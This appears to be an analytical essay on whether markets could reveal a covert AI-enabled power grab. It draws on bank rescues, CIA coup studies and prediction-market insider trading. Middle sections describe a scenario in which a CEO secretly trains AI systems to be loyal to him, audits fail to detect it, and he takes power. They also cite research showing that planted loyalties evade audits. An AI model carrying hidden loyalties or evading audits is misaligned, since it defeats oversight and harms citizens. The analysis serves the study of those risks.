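The effect of the fall is harder to judge. The Senate had changed the bill in the meantime, which may have led some members to switch, and leaders of both parties had also promised to try again. The four days between the votes suggest that a large enough fall in prices can hurry a legislature, but the evidence is weaker than for AIG, where the records show officials working towards a payment due the next day.

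### Signals that officials tolerated

The state acted in all three cases, so considering only them would overstate the power of market signals. During the same crisis of 2007 and 2008, officials sometimes saw a signal and held back.

Banks began to distrust one another well before Lehman failed. The FCIC tracked the extra interest banks charged each other for one-month loans, which rises when they fear the borrower might not repay. It rose just after the crisis began in August 2007 and peaked more than a year later. In October 2007, staff at the New York Fed were already sending Geithner notes about AIG's falling share price.

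Officials responded in that period, but mostly in steps and mostly when a firm was about to fail. Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis The Endgame* dates a second phase of the crisis to March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns suffered a run and the Fed lent directly to firms other than banks for the first time since the Great Depression. In July Congress gave the Treasury power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies. Congress passed the general rescue law almost fourteen months after the first strains. More expensive loans between banks hurt many firms a little, but would not cause any one of them to default on a particular day.

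Lehman Brothers is the harder case, because its signal was at least as strong as AIG's. It funded much of its business with repos, very short loans against securities, and in the week of 8 September its lenders stopped renewing them. Its clearing banks, which processed its payments, also demanded collateral. Stories.Finance's *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, by a consultant who worked for Lehman's bankruptcy examiner, concludes that these demands, chiefly JPMorgan's, determined the day it failed. The comparison below draws partly on Ball's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), which examines the records of Lehman's failure and compares it with the Fed's rescues of AIG and other firms.

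| | Lehman Brothers | AIG |
|---|---|---|
| Day on which it would default | Monday 15 September | Wednesday 17 September |
| Loan it needed | About $88 billion (Ball's estimate) | $85 billion at first |
| What it could pledge | At least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed lending programme accepted (Ball's estimate) | Assets that included shares in its insurance companies, which were hard to value |
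| What officials did | Told it to file for bankruptcy | Lent it the money |

In his first explanation, eight days after Lehman failed, Bernanke said that its troubles had been well known for some time. The high price of insuring its debt showed that investors saw failure as a real possibility, so officials judged that investors had had time to protect themselves. On this reasoning, a strong market signal made it safer for the state to do nothing.

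Bernanke later withdrew that account. According to The Independent's *Bernanke*, he said in 2010 that the Fed had been powerless to save Lehman and that he had kept quiet about this because saying so would have worsened the panic. The Fed may lend only against adequate collateral, and he maintained that Lehman did not have enough. Ball disputes this. He found no sign in the records that officials examined Lehman's collateral before the bankruptcy or that the law kept them from lending. He thinks Paulson decided to let Lehman fail, although the power to decide belonged to the Fed, because Paulson feared the political consequences of another bailout and underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* doubts that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lawfully have lent to it if it wasn't, and that a loan would have done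 much to limit the crisis.

Ball's evidence is strong on what officials discussed that weekend and weaker on what Lehman's assets were worth, which depends on estimates that reasonable people still dispute. Bernanke holds that officials saw the deadline but lacked the legal power to lend, while Ball holds that they had the power and chose not to use it. Which of them is right matters less for the link between signals and action, because in both accounts the run forced officials to decide quickly, and they decided against a loan. On Sunday afternoon the New York Fed's general counsel told Lehman's executives to file for bankruptcy by midnight.

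The law gave officials few options other than a bailout or a disorderly bankruptcy. In testimony published by the Federal Reserve (2010), Bernanke asked for another option, a procedure like the one that already existed for failing banks. The FDIC used such a procedure for SVB in 2023, taking over the bank the day after the run.

Most of the signals that forced a decision involved a date on which a particular firm or group of funds would fail to pay. The strain between banks in 2007 had no such date, and officials tolerated it for over a year. The fall in prices after the House vote was an exception, but it came so soon after the vote that members could hardly attribute it to anything else.

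Whether officials decided to help depended mainly on whether they expected the losses to spread to people who had not prepared for them. They thought Lehman's creditors had been warned but did not think AIG's had, and by Tuesday they had also seen a day of trading after Lehman failed. The decision also depended on legal power and money, which the Fed and the Bank of England could find within a day but the Treasury could get only through Congress.

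There are so few cases that anyone can fit an explanation to them afterwards, and the cases are not independent. A former senior AIG executive told GAO that if AIG's crisis had come before Lehman's, the Fed would have let AIG fail too. If the executive was right, officials acted quickly on 16 September partly because they had watched Lehman fail the day before. A state facing the first emergency of its kind would have no such example to prompt it.

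## Why a covert power grab need not disturb markets

Silicon Valley Bank, AIG and the British LDI funds were about to run out of cash, and their creditors could demand payment. A company whose leaders were secretly plotting to control a government would probably keep paying its creditors on time.

### A failing bank and a plotting developer

| | Failing bank | AI developer with a covert plot |
|---|---|---|
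| Who holds a claim that loses value? | Uninsured depositors, lenders, counterparties, shareholders | Possibly nobody. Citizens lose most, and they hold no claim |
| Can holders withdraw on demand? | Depositors can | Shareholders can only sell to someone else, and most lenders wait until the loan is due |
| Do holders know? | Yes, and they know that the others know | Only the plotters know |
| Which way would the price move? | Down | Nowhere while the plot stays secret, and up or down if investors learned of it |

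A bank failure hurts people roughly in proportion to the money they have in the bank, so those with the most to lose can also do the most to start a run. A power grab would mainly hurt citizens, who would lose their say in how their country is run. They can't sell that say, so no price falls when it becomes less secure. Some may own a few of the developer's shares through a pension fund, but those shares might well go up.

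An investor who found out about the plot would have little reason to sell on the citizens' behalf. Selling would not stop the plotters or protect the investor from the new regime, and the buyer would then own the shares. So the investor would decide based on what the shares were likely to be worth.

Suppose a share is worth $100 without a plot. If the plot fails, prosecutions and seizures cut it to $40. If the plot succeeds, the company controls much of the economy and the share is worth $300. With a probability *p* of success, the share is worth

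300*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

which is more than $100 whenever *p* is above about 23%. But the new ruler might ignore the other shareholders and leave them with nothing. The share is then worth 40(1 − *p*), and any news of the plot lowers the price. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the price really does depend on how the plotters would treat their fellow shareholders, which investors would have to guess. (Shares in some firms did rise ahead of secretly planned coups that stood to benefit them.)

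Selling a share also affects a company much less than withdrawing a deposit affects a bank, because the bank has to pay out cash and the developer doesn't. A lower share price makes it harder to raise new money and upsets employees who are paid in shares, but it doesn't set a date on which the company will default.

Developers that lose money depend on investors. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although much of that was a one-off charge. Investors could eventually halt such a company by refusing to put in more money, but this would probably take months or years, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November.

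Customers are a closer match for depositors because many of them can cancel at short notice. But they would first need to know about the plot. Even then, they would have no reason to race one another as depositors do in a bank run, because a customer who leaves later is no worse off for having waited.

Inspections might not reveal the plot either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors rarely detected a planted loyalty, though they did somewhat better when they knew whom the model served.

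### What investors would see in Kastner's scenario

Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from July 2027. The story contains little about finance, so the market effects below are inferences. They assume that OpenBrain and its rivals are publicly traded.

The plot begins in August 2027. OpenBrain already has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that outperform humans, and its chief executive expects the government to step in soon. Before it does, he has the company's systems secretly trained to be loyal to him, and he puts off deciding how to use that loyalty. Customers notice no difference, so revenue continues. The extra training costs little by the standards of a frontier developer, lenders still receive their interest, and chip suppliers and rivals carry on as usual. OpenBrain's shares might swing wildly that month because AI is advancing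 so quickly, but the plot would not add to the swings. By the time the plot is complete, the chief executive has largely secured power.

Later in 2027 the President puts a committee of officials and company representatives in charge of OpenBrain's main decisions. This could easily cause the first large fall in the company's shares, since investors tend to dislike governments taking control of companies. Lenders might become nervous too, or they might relax because they think the state would now never let OpenBrain fail. Suppliers would wonder who would sign their contracts, and rivals would wonder whether the government would take control of them next. Anyone who treated the falling price as an alarm would conclude that the government had gone too far, so the first clear market signal in this story would push the state towards less oversight, even though it had needed more a few months earlier.

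In early 2028 the government uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival American projects and give their computing power to OpenBrain, under the guise of something like an equal partnership. OpenBrain's expected revenue rises and its shares probably jump. The rivals' shares would fall unless the government compensated them generously, and their lenders would want to know who would pay for the data centres. Chip makers would have one big customer instead of several, and it could bargain harder.

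Markets have the best chance of helping at this stage. The plot makes the rivals' shares less valuable, and their shareholders can afford lawyers and lobbyists. The rival chief executives are suspicious and get permission to audit OpenBrain's AI, but the audits find nothing, and officials attribute the complaints to envy. A crash in the rivals' shares would hardly change the officials' minds, because the government had just taken away the rivals' business, and everyone would see that as enough to explain the crash.

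By late 2028, OpenBrain's AI is running robot factories and spreading through the economy, the civil service and the armed forces. The company's revenue and share price rise sharply, it can easily repay its debts, and suppliers of machinery and electricity have more orders than they can fill. Firms that compete with the robot factories lose customers, but investors would see this as ordinary competition.

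An ally of the chief executive then wins the presidential election and appoints him as an adviser, and over the following years the chief executive becomes the real ruler. At first investors would probably welcome the company's ties to the government. Later they might worry that a man above the law could take their shares or refuse to pay the company's bonds. A fall in price at that point would finally be a warning about the power grab, but nobody would still be able to act on it.

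Kastner adds that an AI serving the chief executive looks the same from outside as one that is using him and will later turn on him. Investors would be no better able than anyone else to tell which of the two their company had.

OpenBrain's commanding lead makes the takeover less visible to markets. If several companies had been almost level, the government would have had no obvious reason to give everything to one of them, and the losers would have had strong products and large revenues to defend. The resulting fight would have produced far more market signals, although most would still have reflected the fight rather than the hidden loyalty.

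### What a stock market listing adds

Until 2026, outsiders could follow the share price of a frontier AI developer mainly through Alphabet, which owns Google and has many other businesses. Anthropic then listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and, as Stan reports, closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the main US indexes hit seven-month lows. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) calls the offering the biggest on record.

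The headline of Revell (2026), *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, indicates that the previous record belonged to SpaceX, the rocket company that took over the AI developer xAI, so SpaceX is already listed. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported at the end of November that SpaceX was close to a merger with the carmaker Tesla. The share price of a company that makes rockets, cars and AI would reveal little about what was happening in its AI division. OpenAI remains private and plans to list in 2027.

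Listed companies in the United States must publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts. They must also report certain events within four business days, including the departure of a chief executive or finance chief. Outsiders learn a good deal about money and senior staff from these disclosures, but they would learn less about a secret plan. Company insiders write the filings, and the departure of a senior engineer usually doesn't require one. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that shareholders can't sue over pure silence under a central part of the main anti-fraud rule, though they can if the silence makes something else the company said misleading.

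A chief executive who told investors that the company's AI served its customers, while secretly training it to serve him, would be exposed to that kind of lawsuit. But shareholders normally have to show that they lost money when the truth came out, so the lawsuit comes after the deception is discovered. The threat of a lawsuit might still deter some plotters, but it would be less likely to deter someone who expected to control the courts.

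Short sellers seem more promising. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so they profit from finding and publishing bad news about a company. A short seller who could prove that a developer's chief executive was plotting a coup would probably make a fortune, even if the plot would have enriched shareholders had it stayed secret, because the government would have to act and the shares would collapse.

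Short sellers would find it hard to get proof of a hidden loyalty. They often catch fraudulent companies by checking claims about physical things, for instance by counting the lorries leaving a factory that supposedly ships thousands of orders. A hidden loyalty leaves no similar physical evidence. Shares in a newly listed company can also be scarce and expensive to borrow. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, less than a tenth of the company.

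A listing also gives more people a financial stake in the company. Revell reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for ordinary investors, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned the company in October that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. If the shares crashed, many voters would lose money, and Congress might respond as quickly as it did in 2008. The same voters would lose money if the government shut down the company's main product on a suspicion. Broad share ownership could therefore speed up a rescue while making the state slower to restrain the developer.

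### How Anthropic's shares moved on 30 November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed up 15.9%, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026).

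Economists usually study this kind of reaction with an event study, which measures a security's abnormal return around a dated event. The abnormal return is the difference between the actual return and the return expected from general market movements. The Nasdaq index rose by 1.4% that day. If Anthropic's shares normally moved one for one with the index, their abnormal return was about 14.5 percentage points.

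But that assumption is little more than a guess. Researchers normally estimate a share's relationship with the market from months of past trading, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. They were also extremely volatile. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) records an 11% rise on the previous trading day, before any announcement that could explain it.

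Investors had other reasons to buy on the Monday. Alphabet gained 7.35% and the security company Palo Alto Networks 10.14%, though neither had announced a delay. A Chinese market report, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), attributes Anthropic's rise to rumours of better revenue than expected and doesn't mention the delay. Its figures imply that the shares had been back at roughly their $83 offer price the Wednesday before, so part of the jump may have been a recovery. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when investors had already had a chance to react to Amodei's post.

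Investors may have liked the delay, or they may have ignored it and bought for other reasons. If nobody can tell which explanation is right for a public announcement with an exact time, it is hard to see how an official could detect a secret event from the same price. The official also could not use the price to check whether Amodei was right that there had been no incident.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

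A developer's share price mostly reflects the profits its owners expect. Government bond prices might be a more useful signal, because they depend on how investors expect the whole economy and their own lives to turn out.

The price today of a bond that pays $1 in *h* years reflects how much investors value having an extra dollar at that time. The yield follows from the price:

yield = (1 / price)^(1/*h*) − 1

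If people expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar in 20 years matters less to them, so they pay less for a 20-year bond and its yield rises. The yield also rises if they think AI may kill them before the bond pays out, because they have less reason to save. But greater uncertainty about how they will fare can lower the yield, because it leads people to save more.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates and were still lower six weeks after the release. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, enough to raise the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. To check that this was not chance, they compared the release dates with randomly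 chosen dates in the same years. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

In a simple model, the average release lowered either the economic growth that investors expected, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Either would be an odd response to news that AI is progressing faster. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that fit the same data. For example, AI might enrich wealthy households that save a lot and want safe assets, or it might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

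The result also depends on which models one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero. Björkegren also points out that the effects in an earlier version of the original study add up to an implausibly large amount. By those estimates, the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was around 4.25%.

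The result for shares is more intuitive. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares firms whose shares tend to move with AI news to firms whose shares don't. The exposed firms' shares did about 1.1% better over the three days surrounding 29 frontier releases, but only about 0.3% better surrounding 36 releases by other developers.

Investors seem to pay attention to AI even when trading assets other than AI companies' shares, so they could presumably react to a power grab if they heard about one. But these studies average over dozens of public events with known dates, and a plot is a single event with no public date. The direction of the market's reaction would also be unclear. Investors who feared that a dictator would confiscate their savings might save less and push yields up, or they might rush into government bonds and push yields down.

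Yields seem to have started falling before the models came out, which is one hint that prices can move before an announcement. Andrews and Farboodi note that outside experts had early access to at least some of the models. A plot that many people knew about might similarly move prices before it became public, but a plotter who relied on AI systems would not need to tell many people.

### Plots that would leave a financial trace

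Not every plot would be as cheap and quiet as Kastner's. Plotters might need computing power, money or people, and investors watch all of these.

The resource a covert power grab would most obviously take from the business is computing power, since chips the plotters use can't serve customers. But the leader in Davidson's example siphons off only 1% of it, which would cost the business little. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.2 billion, and 1% of that is $162 million. Revenue in those six months was more than three times the total for all of 2025, so investors wouldn't notice the difference.

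If a plot needed as much as 20% of the company's chips, customers would run into delays and limits, some would move to rivals, and revenue would fall short of forecasts. Analysts would look for an explanation, but they would probably suspect a chip shortage or bad management long before treason, unless someone outside the company was monitoring how it used its computers.

How much the plotters would have to spend depends on their route to power. If they meant to build their own weapons, AI could do the research, but they would still have to buy land, metal, machinery and electricity. Those purchases would leave records, and an auditor might question why a software company was buying explosives. If the plotters instead planted hidden loyalties in military robots that the government had ordered, the government would pay for the robots, and the company's accounts would show a profitable contract.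 Forethought also describes plotters hacking into robots that the armed forces already own, which would require no factory. The financial traces would therefore be strongest for the slower and clumsier plots, which the state is more likely to catch anyway.

Staff departures are easier for outsiders to see. People who are asked to do something terrible may resign, and a wave of resignations among security or alignment staff would be worth investigating. But staff at AI companies already resign over safety quite often, and they say so publicly. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before it listed. On the day of the listing, a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters, and the shares still closed 17% above the offer price. Investors seem to treat such departures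 as part of a familiar argument. A departure connected with a plot could look much the same, at least until the person explained why they had left.

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a struggle for control can become visible quickly. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The company's president resigned within hours. OpenAI had no listed shares, but shares in Microsoft, its largest investor, fell by almost 2% that day. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and its shares rose to a record. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the company announced that he would return, with a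 largely new board.

This looks a lot like a bank run. Staff could leave at once, each knew the others were considering it, and the board had only days before the company might have no one left. Private investors and employees settled the matter without help from the state.

But the dispute became public because the directors announced Altman's removal. They had discussed it privately for weeks, and Microsoft found out only shortly before everyone else. There is also no evidence that Altman was attempting anything like the plots discussed here, so the case is useful only as evidence of how quickly people noticed a fight. Their reaction helped Altman rather than the board that was supposed to oversee him. Staff and investors had a great deal of money at stake in OpenAI's survival, and the quickest way to protect it was to bring him back. A board that had discovered a real plot might have faced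 the same pressure, particularly if it couldn't reveal its evidence.

It took far longer to establish the causes of the dispute than to learn that it existed. OpenAI's new board hired an outside law firm to investigate, and the company did not publish a summary of the findings until March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the company's finances.

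## Whether prices can reveal a secret plan

A share price can move before the public learns a secret, because people who know it sometimes trade on it or tip off others who do. If a plot at an AI developer leaked to traders, officials might notice an unusual price movement long before a witness came forward. Economists have been able to test this idea on secret coup plans from the Cold War because the US government later released many of the dates of its decisions.

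### Share prices before CIA-backed coups

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, looked for CIA attempts to change a regime that had taken property from a publicly traded company, where the planning documents were open to researchers. Five countries qualified: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile.

The companies had a lot to gain, since a new regime always returned their property after a successful coup. Iran had nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's oilfields and refinery. Guatemala had taken most of United Fruit's property there, and Chile had taken the copper mines of Anaconda and Kennecott. In Congo, the Belgian mining company Union Minière feared taxes and nationalisation if the copper province of Katanga stayed in the new state. Eleven companies in the sample had lost property in Cuba. American Sugar Refining lost the equivalent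 of about 95% of its market value, and Coca-Cola lost about 3%.

To date the secret decisions, the economists used official CIA timelines and, for Belgium's part in Congo, a historian's chronology. They counted a date if a head of government, a minister or the head of an intelligence agency approved a coup, or if officials set aside at least $1 million for one. They also included the day in January 1961 when Congo's first prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, was killed. His death was not announced for almost four weeks. This gave 22 dates. The events on 17 of them made a coup more likely, and those on the other five, mostly cancellations, made one less likely. For Iran, the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, approved the plan in June 1953, Winston Churchill approved it on 1 July, and President Eisenhower approved it on 11 July. The coup began in mid-August.

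Dube and colleagues calculated abnormal returns by adjusting for the movement of the market as a whole and for differences in return between small and large companies, cheap and expensive shares, and recent winners and losers.

They then adjusted for how much each company had at stake. United Fruit had lost assets in Guatemala worth about 15% of its market value, and its shares rose by an abnormal 2.4% in the four days beginning with an authorisation. Dividing 2.4% by 15% gives 16%, the expected rise for a company that had lost everything it owned. Across the five countries, this adjusted figure averaged 9.4% over four days and 13.4% over sixteen. The typical company in the sample had much less at stake, so its shares rose by only about 1.6% in the first four days.

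Several checks suggest that the secret decisions caused the rises. When the economists moved all the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 days, the effect disappeared. Similar companies in the same industries, which had nothing to gain from a coup, showed no effect either. Prices also reacted to plans that were never carried out. When officials called off one operation, the shares of a fully nationalised company fell by 11.7% within four days. With so few dates, a few chance rises could distort the average, so the economists also counted how many of the 22 returns beat the median return from before the nationalisations. Eighteen did, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 tries.

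The effect is clear for Guatemala and Iran, but Chile's is too small to distinguish from zero. Congo's is the largest, but newspapers covered the country and its leader on every one of its dates, so public news may explain part of it. When the economists dropped all days with such coverage, they lost Congo and more than two thirds of their observations, and the average four-day rise in the remaining countries was 12.5%.

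The Cuban operations, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and a later plan that President Kennedy's government abandoned, had no effect on prices. Newspapers had reported so much about the invasion beforehand that Kennedy complained Castro didn't need spies in the United States. Traders may therefore have learned nothing from the secret approvals, or they may have expected the operations to fail. Dube and colleagues can't rule out either explanation.

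For the four coups that succeeded, the authorisations together moved prices about three times as much as the coups themselves, mostly because a typical operation went through two or three authorisations and each one added to the price. A single authorisation raised the shares of a fully nationalised company by an average of 14.6% over 13 days, compared with 11.8% on the new government's first day. By the time the coup began, traders had already priced in most of its value.

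The study can't establish who was trading, although many people were in a position to trade on the plans. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan coup, had sat on United Fruit's board. The telephone company ITT, which had a former CIA director on its board, offered the agency $1 million to overthrow Chile's president. The Belgian minister who drove the planning against Lumumba was the nephew of an administrator of Union Minière.

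### What the targets could have learned at the time

Economists found these effects decades later, when they already knew the secret dates. A government trying to save itself would have had to notice the rises as they happened. The table compares the estimated rise after an authorisation with how much the same shares ordinarily move. The last column gives a rough four-day figure, calculated by doubling the standard deviation of the daily returns.

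| Company and country | Assets lost, as a share of market value | Estimated rise over four days | Ordinary four-day movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Iranian, Iran | 31% | 2.3% | about 4% |
| United Fruit, Guatemala | 15% | 2.4% | about 2% |
| Union Minière, Congo | 34% | 7.6% | about 5% |
| Anaconda, Chile | 67% | 1.1% | about 5% |

An Iranian official who followed Anglo-Iranian's shares in July 1953 would have seen nothing unusual. If officials had raised an alarm whenever a four-day return was in the highest tenth, they would have detected eight of the 22 decisions. They would also have raised around six false alarms a year for each country's shares, because a year of trading contains about 63 four-day periods.

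The rises also looked like good news. People tend to attribute a rise in an oil company's shares to oil prices, new contracts or a possible settlement with the government, and only someone who already suspected a coup had a reason to interpret it differently. In Iran, a settlement would have been a natural guess, and that guess would have reassured the government when it should have been worried.

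For prices to reveal the coups, there also had to be a listed company that stood to gain and an informed person willing to trade. Anthropic's listing meets the first condition for one AI developer, but an informed trader is less certain. Planning a Cold War coup took two or three governments, their intelligence agencies, exiles, soldiers and sometimes the companies themselves, and any of these people could talk. An AI-enabled plot would involve only a few people, all of whom would risk prison by drawing attention to themselves. They might also expect to gain so much from the plot that they would have little interest in profiting from the shares.

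### Trading before attacks and raids

More recently, Jackson and Mitts (2023), in *Trading on Terror?*, found a spike in short selling of a New York-listed fund that tracks Israeli shares, days before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In September, traders sold an average of 1,581 of the fund's shares short each day, or 17% of its trading volume, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?* On 2 October, short sales made up nearly all of the day's trading, according to Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023).

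The paper's first version said that short sellers had made 3.2 billion shekels by betting against Bank Leumi, Israel's largest bank. Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War* points out that this was 100 times too much. Israel's exchange quotes share prices in agorot, hundredths of a shekel, and the two law professors had read them as shekels. They published a correction three days after the original. According to Full Fact's *Headline about Israelis selling shares ahead of 7 October attack is fake*, the Tel Aviv exchange called the report inaccurate and the Israel Securities Authority said it was dropping the matter. Mitts replied that the authority had not examined short selling in the New York fund, which the mistake did not affect.

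The main finding survives the correction, but it is less impressive than it sounds. Judging by September's figures, only about 9,300 of the fund's shares changed hands on a normal day. One large investor with an ordinary reason to worry about Israeli shares could have produced the spike, and short-sale totals don't show who sold or why. Even if someone did know about the attack beforehand, it still surprised Israel's intelligence services, and the analysis of the trades appeared two months later.

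Prediction markets provide better evidence. People in these markets buy contracts that pay $1 if a certain event happens, so a price of 10 cents means traders put the chance at about 10%. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, with betting on a raid he had helped to plan. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he worked from around 8 December 2025 on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 26 December he opened an account on Polymarket, the prediction market where most of the suspicious trading has taken place. Over the following week he allegedly bet about $33,000 on outcomes such as US forces entering Venezuela by the end of January. The raid took place before dawn on 3 January, and prosecutors put his profit at about $410,000.

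This was the first time the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, had brought insider-trading charges over such contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection was due to begin on 7 December 2026. His lawyers say the information was already public, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*.

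If the prosecutors are right, someone with almost perfect information traded for a week and the price still revealed little. Judging by the sums, he paid less than 8 cents on average for each dollar he collected. Anyone in Caracas who consulted the market that week would have concluded that a raid was unlikely. Press reports about odd trading appeared only after the President had announced the operation. The charges came 110 days after the raid, even though Polymarket publishes every trade and says it flagged these to the authorities.

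Much the same happened before the US and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that together made about $1.2 million by betting on the strike. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike by that day. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) reports that two weeks before the strike, Israeli authorities indicted two people for allegedly using military intelligence to bet on the previous year's war with Iran.

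Mitts and Ofir also screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for suspicious bets. They scored each trader's position in each market on its size compared with other people's bets and with the trader's own other bets, its profit, its timing and how one-sided it was. The positions they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million. Part of that success rate comes from the selection method, since profit was one of the criteria. They acknowledge that some of the bets may have been lucky, or part of a larger strategy that lost money elsewhere.

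The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) used a simpler measure. It counted bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at a 35% chance or less. Across all of Polymarket, 14% of these bets won. In markets on military and defence matters, 52% did, and among those placed in the last twelve hours before such markets closed, more won than lost. The group warns that traders can also win unusually often because the public misjudged an event, as many people did with Donald Trump's election in 2024. Some of the late bets may have come from people who saw the first news reports before others did. Still, a 52% win rate is hard to explain by these causes alone, and it is consistent with the criminal cases.

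Prediction markets might therefore give a target more warning than share prices did in 1953. Some traders now run AI programs that look for signs of insider betting and copy the bets, which should push the price towards what the insiders know. But *ForesightFlow* (2026), a study of how to measure such leaks, describes a substantial gap between identifying informed trades afterwards and detecting them in real time. Mitts and Ofir's screen, for example, uses the profit on a bet, which nobody can calculate until the outcome is known.

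These markets are poorly suited to revealing a covert plot at an AI developer. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts on whether some event would happen by a certain date. Such a contract, for example on whether a chief executive will leave by June, only works if someone thinks of the event beforehand and everyone can see whether it happened. Traders can't easily bet on whether he will secretly train a model to obey him by June, because no one could settle the bet.

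The Anti-Corruption Data Collective rates the risk of insider trading as highest when an institution such as an army decides the outcome, because many people help prepare the decision. It rates the risk as lower when one person decides. A plot by a few executives is closer to the second case.

### Why a price can be hard to act on

Even if traders find out about the plan and the price fully reflects what they know, officials could have trouble using that price, because traders also try to predict what officials will do.

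Goldstein's *Market-Based Corrective Actions* gives the example of a board that watches the share price to decide whether to replace a chief executive. Investors will pay a moderate price for the shares if the chief executive is bad but they expect the board to replace him. They will pay the same price if he is mediocre and likely to stay, so the board can't tell from the price whether he is bad or mediocre.

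*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that this can leave the market with no price that makes sense. For example, a firm might be either sound and worth 60, or weak and worth 40. A rescue would add 20 to its value but cost the state money, so the state wants to rescue the firm only if it is weak. Traders know which kind of firm it is, but the state sees only the price.

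| What traders expect the state to do | Price if sound | Price if weak | Why the state would not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the firm only if it is weak | 60 | 60 | The prices are the same, so the state can't tell when to act |
| Never rescue it | 60 | 40 | A price of 40 shows that the firm is weak, so the state would rescue it |
| Always rescue it | 80 | 60 | A price of 80 shows that the firm is sound, so the state would not spend the money |

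Whatever traders expect the state to do, their expectation leads it to do something else, and they would anticipate this. Flipping a coin would not help, because if the state rescued both kinds of firm with the same probability, their prices would still differ by 20, which would reveal the weak one. Bond and colleagues suggest that in practice dealers might stop quoting a price for the shares, since they would lose money at any price.

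There is some sign of this in real markets. Bond and colleagues cite research from 2001 which found that the debt of weaker American banks rose in price after examiners gave the banks unexpectedly poor ratings, apparently because investors expected regulators to step in. Similarly, Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, write that during the financial crisis, in the weeks before the government announced its support for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, traders in the two companies' securities were largely guessing what the government would do.

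### How the state's own information helps

The state can avoid the contradiction if it knows something about the firm from another source. In the full model, the firm's value without help can be any number in a range. Suppose the state wants to rescue the firm whenever this value is below 50, and a rescue still adds 20. If the shares trade at 60, the firm is either worth 60 on its own or worth 40 and about to be rescued.

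Now suppose examiners can estimate the firm's unaided value to within 8, and their estimate is 45. The estimate alone can't show whether the firm needs a rescue, because the true value could be anywhere from 37 to 53, on either side of the cutoff. But the price allows only 40 or 60, and the estimate rules out 60, so the firm needs a rescue.

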